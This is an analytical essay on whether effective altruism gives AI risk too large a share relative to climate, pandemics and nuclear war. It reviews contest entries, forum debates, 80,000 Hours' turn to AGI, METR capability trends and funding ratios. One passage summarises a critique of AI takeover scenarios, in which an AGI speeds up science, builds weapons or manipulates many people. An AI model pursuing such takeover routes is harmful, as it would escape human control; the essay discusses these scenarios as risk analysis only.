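At least one unrewarded entry, *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, argued that EA should rank climate change above AI alignment. Ember, an undergraduate studying philosophy and religion, wrote it and compared people who predict an AI apocalypse with some evangelical Christians, arguing that both groups expect a sudden break in history and neither has a good record of prediction. AI researchers had promised too much before, as with Japan's $850 million Fifth Generation project, which ended in disappointment in 1992. Climate science had a much better record. In one assessment of 17 climate models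 published between 1970 and 2000, all had correctly projected warming, and ten had got the amount about right.

This argument's main weakness is that it compares different kinds of prediction. Climate models have a good record of predicting temperature, but a commenter noted that most climate scientists do not predict human extinction, at least in their official work. Ember replied that "apocalyptic" was meant to include disasters short of extinction, such as a nuclear war that killed 99% of people. That makes the comparison fairer but does little to challenge Ord's ranking, because Ord was estimating existential risk. Another commenter, who had worked on climate for almost ten years, said environmentalism had its own apocalyptic streak. A third listed recent cases in which forecasters had underestimated AI. Ember agreed that these made AI risk more credible but would not rank it above climate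 change until AGI existed, which anyone worried about losing control of AGI would consider too late.

*Reasons for my negative feelings towards the AI risk discussion*, by fergusq, was more personal. The writer had belonged to a local EA group since friends founded it, but had stopped going, largely because of those friends' beliefs about AI. The writer worked with language models and saw no sign of an existential threat in them. The writer argued that nobody could disprove claims about future technology or show that today's safety research would affect systems built on different principles. The writer also complained that AI risk had little peer-reviewed research behind it, and that it was not neglected, since many universities and companies worked on safety. These complaints are in some tension, though they could both be true if most of that work concerned ordinary faults rather than human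 extinction.

A reply listed mainstream researchers and institutions that took the danger seriously. Years later, fergusq wrote that the growing number of such groups only strengthened the view that AI was not neglected. This is a difficulty for people who put AI first, because wider support makes the risk more believable but weakens the case for the next EA recruit to work on it.

Both posts appear in the EA Forum's list of tagged entries, with modest scores of 25 and 43 karma. So does a June 2022 post by Garfinkel about how far to defer to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI pessimist. One judge's favourites from the contest included James Fodor's critique of AI takeover scenarios, which are an important part of the case for AI. Fodor questioned whether an AGI could quickly speed up science, build new weapons or manipulate large numbers of people. He wrote that the number of academic papers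 published each year had grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no clear acceleration in scientific or economic progress. He also noted that new technology needs factories, materials and repeated tests, and that the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from design to full production. One reader replied that a society of AIs would think and communicate much faster than people, so ideas would accumulate faster too. Fodor concluded that EA needed much more detailed research on takeover.

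Another judge regretted that *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* had not won a prize. The judge thought it raised important questions about how the field works and quoted a fellow panellist who found it "even-handed and fair - almost to a fault". Its length and academic tone may have counted against it, and the judge expected people who already knew the field to get less from it.

### Why no such entry won

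The panel's makeup is an obvious possible explanation for the results. Its original thirteen members included Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, three CEA employees, a CEA board member and two people from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Many of them worked for organisations that distribute longtermist money or advise the people who do, and the prizes came from another large longtermist funder. One pseudonymous critic, who wrote about EA's dependence on Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, admitted being somewhat tempted not to antagonise the judges. That entry, posted the day before the deadline, warned that a scandal around Bankman-Fried would damage EA. It won nothing, although a judge later recommended it. FTX collapsed about six weeks after the organisers announced the winners.

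But the judges did reward criticism of institutions close to them. They gave $5,000 each to a long list of CEA's failings and to Sempere's attack on $200 million of Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform, with judges stepping aside where they had a conflict. Lin won $20,000 for undermining a standard argument about AI. Open Philanthropy also ran a contest in 2023 for challenges to its views on AI. One of its staff said the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges but had not changed the judges' minds much. Funders were evidently willing to pay for doubts about AI, but it is less clear that they would act on them.

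The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blamed the organisers' framing of the contest. He listed 21 assumptions that he thought they treated as settled, such as utilitarianism (the view that the right act produces the most wellbeing) and the importance of measuring things. In his view, the announcement invited criticism of EA's tactics and, to a lesser extent, its strategy, but discouraged attacks on the framework itself. He particularly objected to the request for constructive proposals, because people who see a problem but have no solution may then say nothing. The judges gave him $1,000, though many disagreed with him. One judge agreed and would have framed the contest differently to attract kinds of criticism that were missing.

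Mowshowitz's complaint explains little about entries on AI's share, because most of their arguments work within the framework. Someone who argues that the next dollar would do more good in biosecurity than in AI accepts nearly everything on Mowshowitz's list that bears on the question, and makes a concrete proposal. His complaint would apply better to an entry like Cremer and Kemp's paper, which rejected the usual way of comparing risks.

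One judge's account of 170 entries, about half the total, better indicates how such arguments might have fared. The judge found dozens of new points, but said that most people repeated old ones, some dating from 2011. The judge wrote that this could mean EA ignores its critics, or that critics don't read earlier work. The judge described some entries as mere disagreements about which cause matters most, "phrased hotly", and was wary of letting the truism that all causes are connected overwhelm focused work. An entry that relied on interactions between risks, as Futerman's talk did, would have had to overcome that wariness.

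Yet the same judge thought EA members did underestimate how uncertain their ranking of causes was, and called this probably the fairest criticism from outsiders. The judge made an exception for AI, arguing that it was now bound to have some major impact, even if not an existential one. Critics of AI's share could fairly object that AI's high rank depends on the existential risk, so a major impact is not enough to justify it.

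Quality probably mattered as well. Ember's central comparison had a serious gap, fergusq gave an honest account of feelings more than a researched case, and Fodor said a lack of time had kept his piece short. None of the three estimated what an extra dollar or worker would achieve in AI and in another field, or showed that a particular project had lost money to AI. An entry that did either would have fitted the judges' criteria well.

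The result may also have been due to chance. About one eligible entry in ten won a prize. If five entries had made AI's share their main subject, and each had average odds, the chance that none won would have been 59% (0.9 to the fifth power). With ten such entries, it would still have been 35%. Nobody outside the panel can say how many there were, because some people entered privately or through the form. The organisers also chose not to publish the full list of finalists, saying they had not vetted the entries enough to highlight them. Roughly thirty finalists won nothing, and without their names outsiders cannot tell whether complaints about AI's share narrowly missed a prize or were rejected at the first reading.

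## The case for putting AI first

People who put AI first can agree with critics that the risk estimates are rough, and that AI ranks high partly because people know so little about it, and still hold that how the other problems turn out depends largely on AI. An AI that does most of the world's research could help people prevent pandemics or limit climate change, but an AI that nobody can control could make all of that work pointless.

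The boldest version of this argument appeared in August 2022, while the criticism contest was still open. In *Longtermists Should Work on AI*, simeon_c and Amber Dawn (2022) concluded that most longtermists who care above all about impact should work on AI, including most of those trained in biology. The ideas came from Siméon Campos, who posts as simeon_c, and he put his confidence in the claim at over 75%.

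### Moving almost everyone to AI

simeon_c expected AI that transforms the world within a few decades, citing the Cotra forecast that Lin's prize-winning review criticised. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, might kill everyone. It might have goals unlike ours but do no harm. Or it might share our goals and speed up the growth of whatever we value. Since the likely outcomes were extremely good or extremely bad, he thought it was hard for a longtermist to be neutral about AI.

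A commenter, MathiasKB, suggested that intelligence might instead level off not far above the human level, or that AI might become superhuman in one field without the skill carrying over to others. simeon_c replied that even human-level AI would be powerful, because people could copy it and run it very fast. MathiasKB found much of this plausible but did not trust any untested model that far, arguing that engineers can hardly design a bicycle that works the first time.

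The next premise is that nothing else is likely to kill everyone. simeon_c assumed that about 1,000 survivors would be enough for humanity to recover. He argued that if a virus infected everyone and killed 99% of them, which he thought almost impossible, tens of millions would remain, and even a state trying to kill the survivors would struggle to get the number below 1,000. He applied the same reasoning to nuclear winter. He said he would be wrong if humanity needed more than 1% of its present population to survive, or if civilisation usually failed to recover even with that many people left.

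Another reason he discounted pandemics was that the most dangerous virus would spread unnoticed, and he expected metagenomic sequencing to make that much harder within a few years. This sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal unknown pathogens. But people have to build and run it. If pandemic risk is low partly because biosecurity specialists are about to lower it, moving most of them to AI could raise it again.

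simeon_c challenged doubters to tell a story, with probabilities, in which a bioweapon or nuclear war kills everyone. Ben Stewart answered that a detailed story about bioweapons could itself be dangerous to publish. simeon_c largely agreed, and thought even private sharing unwise: if ten people each have a 95% chance of keeping a secret, it stays secret only about 60% of the time. That weakens his challenge, because silence from people who know about bioweapons is then poor evidence that they have no such story.

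Arepo, who also disputed Ord's optimism about recovery, pointed out that a survivable collapse still adds to existential risk if civilisation sometimes fails to recover. If it fails one time in ten, a tenth of the chance of collapse is existential risk. simeon_c replied that pandemics would then need more than a 5% chance of causing a collapse this century to defeat his argument. He was dividing people roughly in proportion to risk, and a tenth of 5% is 0.5%, one twentieth of Ord's 10% estimate for AI.

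That 0.5% threshold is fairly low. If half of all collapses were permanent, a 1% chance of collapse would reach it. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, about 3.3%, is nearly seven times as high, and the same rule would then keep about a quarter of longtermists on pandemics. simeon_c wanted at least 95% of longtermists on AI, and probably nearer 99%, if personal preferences played no part. His advice therefore depends heavily on his being right that Ord greatly overestimated the risk from pandemics.

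His 95% is less extreme than it sounds, because he counted community building, earning money to donate and designing web pages for 80,000 Hours as AI work. Stefan Schubert objected that such jobs can help with AI risk without being about AI. Tom Shlomi agreed that AI would determine most of the future's value, but thought someone very well suited to nuclear policy might still reduce existential risk more by staying there. Shlomi added that a catastrophe short of extinction would change whether, when and how people build AGI. This version of the case for AI is easier to defend than simeon_c's, because it implies only that every longtermist should consider how their work affects AI and think seriously about switching, not that nearly all of them should switch.

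### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but still produced material on others. In March 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced that the organisation would put its new effort into helping people manage the arrival of AGI. Its staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, saw a chance to influence it before laws and norms were settled, and believed they could move more people into this work.

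They relied partly on a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the predicted date for AGI had moved from the late 2050s, as of early 2022, to 2030. David Mathers objected that an AI could meet the question's criteria by passing some tests, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person, without ever doing a job that takes weeks. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said it was included mainly to show how far forecasts had shifted.

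The change was uneven across the organisation. Its existing articles stayed online, but it would publish no new ones on subjects unrelated to AGI. It went ahead with a book version of its general career guide. Advisers would still talk to people interested in other problems but hold them to a higher bar, and headhunting was already about AI. The share of podcast episodes about AI was to rise from roughly 40% to about 80%. In the announcement, the organisation acknowledged that other areas would become more neglected, and invited someone to start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. This is better evidence of crowding out than most of the funding figures, because an organisation openly stated that it was moving its staff's time from other causes to AI.

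In the top-rated comment, Rockwell argued for a separate AI organisation that would leave the old 80,000 Hours intact. Rockwell also argued that the urgency applies to other fields, because if transformative AI is five years away, people who have spent their careers on nuclear weapons or pandemics need to be doing their best work now. Cody Fenwick, a staff member, mostly agreed, and said the new strategy included such work where it mattered to a world with advanced AI.

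Other readers thought the organisation would lose people it might eventually have brought to AI. Romain Barbe found EA while looking for general career advice and thought an AI careers site would have put him off. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority and gave the largest part of his donations to AI. zdgroff, who works on AI full-time, cited survey results in which about 30% of EA members said they would not have joined a movement that ignored their top cause. Arden Koehler, who runs the website, accepted that the audience might shrink but hoped that urgency would attract new readers, such as older people. She thought the change could still do more good overall because careers differ so much in impact.

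Jakob Lohmar argued that EA needs one careers service covering all causes, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate. Jason replied that EA also needs a strong AI careers service quickly, and that 80,000 Hours is the obvious candidate for that too. The choice depends on which gap another organisation could fill sooner. Probably Good, a smaller careers adviser, already covered many causes, which strengthens the case for 80,000 Hours focusing on AI. But 80,000 Hours' reputation and search traffic, built over thirteen years, are harder to replace.

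The most practical objection came from untanglerfish, who wanted a public commitment to return to a broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated test by 2030. The announcement said only that staff planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. The later version, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, still lists no such signs, but its forecast has changed. Until January 2026 the page referred to AGI by 2030. It now says "within the next decade", and a footnote explains that the organisation thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period more than a 50% chance. A delay of a few years needn't undo the strategy, but without a stated condition readers can't tell how long a delay would justify changing it.

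### What fast progress shows

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

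AI may also be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

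Progress is slower where success is hard to score. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America also reported. More fundamentally, Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale with equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer, so doubling task length does not mean doubling ability.

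Even so, these results make it very hard to put AI last on the grounds that AGI is generations away. They also make AI more urgent relative to slower risks. If Ord's 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics is spread evenly over the century, about 1 in 300 falls in the next ten years. If AGI arrives in that time and all of his 1 in 10 risk from AI falls within the decade, AI is thirty times as dangerous as engineered pandemics over the decade, compared with three times over the century. This assumes that AGI either ends humanity or makes pandemics much easier to prevent afterwards, and that AI doesn't help anyone build a pathogen first, which would bring pandemic risk forward as well.

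But the right share for AI depends on more than how fast AI is progressing. zdgroff noted that timelines had shortened, but that the case for AGI as an existential risk had not obviously become stronger. Short timelines also reduce what a new recruit can do. MacAskill considered a typical student group member who is 20 in 2025 and needs about three years to become useful in AI safety, and so starts contributing in 2028 at the earliest. If AGI comes very soon, which is when extra safety researchers would matter most, that student starts too late to do much. An experienced engineer or a grant made this month could help sooner, so fast progress is a better argument for spending on AI now than for steering every undergraduate towards it.

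Timelines could also lengthen again. MacAskill pointed out that recent progress has relied on a rapid increase in investment, which cannot continue indefinitely. If better-than-human AI hasn't arrived before that increase ends, the chance that it arrives in any later year will fall considerably.

### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

simeon_c's argument needs a very large moral gap between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody. Most of that gap consists of people who do not exist yet. The forecaster Eli Lifland made the general point in a contest entry, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022). Some EA members had suggested introducing existential risk without longtermism, since nobody wants to die. Lifland argued that this may be enough to make people care about existential risk, but not enough to rank it above global health or above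 catastrophes that leave survivors.

By a rough calculation, spending on AI and spending on global health are close if only people alive today count. If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, then $1 billion saves 200,000 people, or one in 40,000 of those now alive. To do better, $1 billion spent on AI has to cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 40,000. It might, but nobody can measure a change that small. In comments on the 80,000 Hours announcement, Michael Dickens thought the best health charities probably did better in the near term, while Greg Colbourn thought campaigning for a pause in AI development could be far more cost-effective. Once future people count, the benefit of preventing extinction can be many times larger, which puts spending on AI well ahead.

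The same choice affects AI's lead over other risks. The table compares AI with nuclear war. Its first three rows use Ord's estimates, which are 10% for AI and, for nuclear war, a 0.05% chance of direct extinction and a 0.5% chance of collapse. The last two rows use made-up figures to show the effect of counting only people alive now.

| What counts as a loss | AI | Nuclear war | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
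| Existential catastrophe; civilisation recovers from 9 collapses in 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 100 to 1 |
| The same, but it recovers from half | 10% | 0.3% | 33 to 1 |
| The same, but it never recovers | 10% | 0.55% | 18 to 1 |
| Present lives only; 10% chance of a war that kills a quarter of humanity | 10% | 2.5% | 4 to 1 |
| The same, but half of AI catastrophes leave people alive | 5% | 2.5% | 2 to 1 |

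AI stays ahead in every row, so a critic who wants to rank nuclear war first needs different estimates as well as different values. Nuclear security could still be the better use of the next dollar, because it receives much less money. Coefficient Giving alone expects to spend over $1 billion on AI in 2026, while Todd guessed that all philanthropy for nuclear security came to about $30 million in 2024, a ratio of at least 33 to 1. If an equal percentage increase in funding removed an equal fraction of each risk, the next dollar would do more good in nuclear security whenever the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk was below that, as it is in the last three rows.

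This is a serious argument for small nuclear grants, but it leaves out what governments spend on nuclear security, and philanthropists may have little influence over nuclear arsenals. MacAskill thought the case for AI depended less on valuing the far future than people suppose, because the changes will come so soon that ordinary concern for future generations is enough. That is a more convincing reason to take AI seriously than to rank it a hundred times above nuclear war.

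### Where biosecurity ends and AI begins

Some of the dispute is about labels. A team trying to stop terrorists from using AI to design a virus works on both AI and biosecurity, so its budget can be counted under either. 80,000 Hours decides what to promote by asking how much the work "helps make AI go better", not how much it concerns AI. Its job board therefore treats biosecurity and nuclear security as relevant to AGI, and the higher bar has mostly affected jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate. MacAskill, by contrast, lists biorisk separately.

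How grants are classified can have a large effect on the totals. AI made up 84% of Coefficient Giving's combined 2025 commitments to AI and biosecurity. If half of the biosecurity money went to threats involving AI, counting it as AI spending would raise AI's share to 92%. If a tenth of the AI money went to preventing biological misuse, counting it as biosecurity spending would lower AI's share to 76%. No one has published the breakdown needed to choose between these figures.

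A more informative test is whether a project would still be useful if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Protective masks, vaccines and sequencing would be, because they work against a pathogen regardless of who or what designed it, while a filter that stops a chatbot from answering questions about viruses would not. By this test, much biosecurity work prompted by AI is still ordinary pandemic preparedness, and critics who want more of that should welcome the money even if a funder classifies it as AI spending. They would have a better complaint if funders supported only the filters, or if biosecurity groups had to describe all their work in terms of AI to get a grant.

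### Separate movements or a longer list

One way to handle the disagreement is to separate the two communities. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, Barnes (2023) tentatively preferred that AI safety grow within the machine learning world, while EA grew through other causes and as a community in its own right. EA would then relate to AI safety much as it does to global health, which has many institutions of its own. MacAskill had suggested something similar in his comment about AI safety "eating EA".

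Separation would give general EA groups room to compare causes again, but it would do less for pandemics and nuclear war. Barnes left longtermist causes other than AI out of his diagrams for simplicity, and a commenter on the post asked where they belonged. Another commenter worried about who would leave if EA started to feel like an AI group. EA spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, when worldwide development assistance for health was nearly $70 billion. Health specialists can therefore easily find a community elsewhere, while people who study nuclear winter have far fewer options.

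Some of this sorting has happened without a plan. In a Forum discussion in 2026, a member who works outside AI said many people like them accept that AI is the most important issue, but have spent years building other careers, often on EA's earlier advice, and do not intend to start again. They now get more from conferences in their own fields. Another member thought AI safety jobs had become so competitive that one more applicant added very little.

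MacAskill proposed a different solution in October 2025. He wanted EA to take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, and thought it would do more good by spreading people and money over more causes. About 15% of members would work outside the established areas at first, rising to 30% or more, and the newer causes would fill at least 30% of introductory courses. Of the sixteen causes on his illustrative list, eleven are new. Seven of those directly concern AI, such as its character, its legal rights and its use in coups, and the other four include space governance and protecting democracy. The list keeps biorisk but omits nuclear war and climate change. However, MacAskill said that members should judge for themselves where they can do the most good, and that he plans to reassess his own focus after about five years.

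The most substantial criticism of the plan is a case for focusing even more on AI. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubted that anyone could solve problems such as AI welfare without pausing AI development for decades, and feared that a movement devoted to solving them would become overconfident and resist a pause. MacAskill replied that short delays are worth the most, and that extending a delay from six months to a year should help at least as much as extending it from ten years to twenty. Wei Dai answered that this may not hold when several problems all need solving. Suppose the chance of solving one problem is 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. With four such independent problems, the chance of solving them all rises from 6% to 32% to 59%, and the second decade adds slightly more than the first.

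Citing MacAskill's own support for pausing once AI reaches human level, Michael Dickens argued in April 2026 that preparing for a pause was at least as important as the top causes on MacAskill's list. A pause would need an international agreement, defined limits and a way of tracking AI chips.
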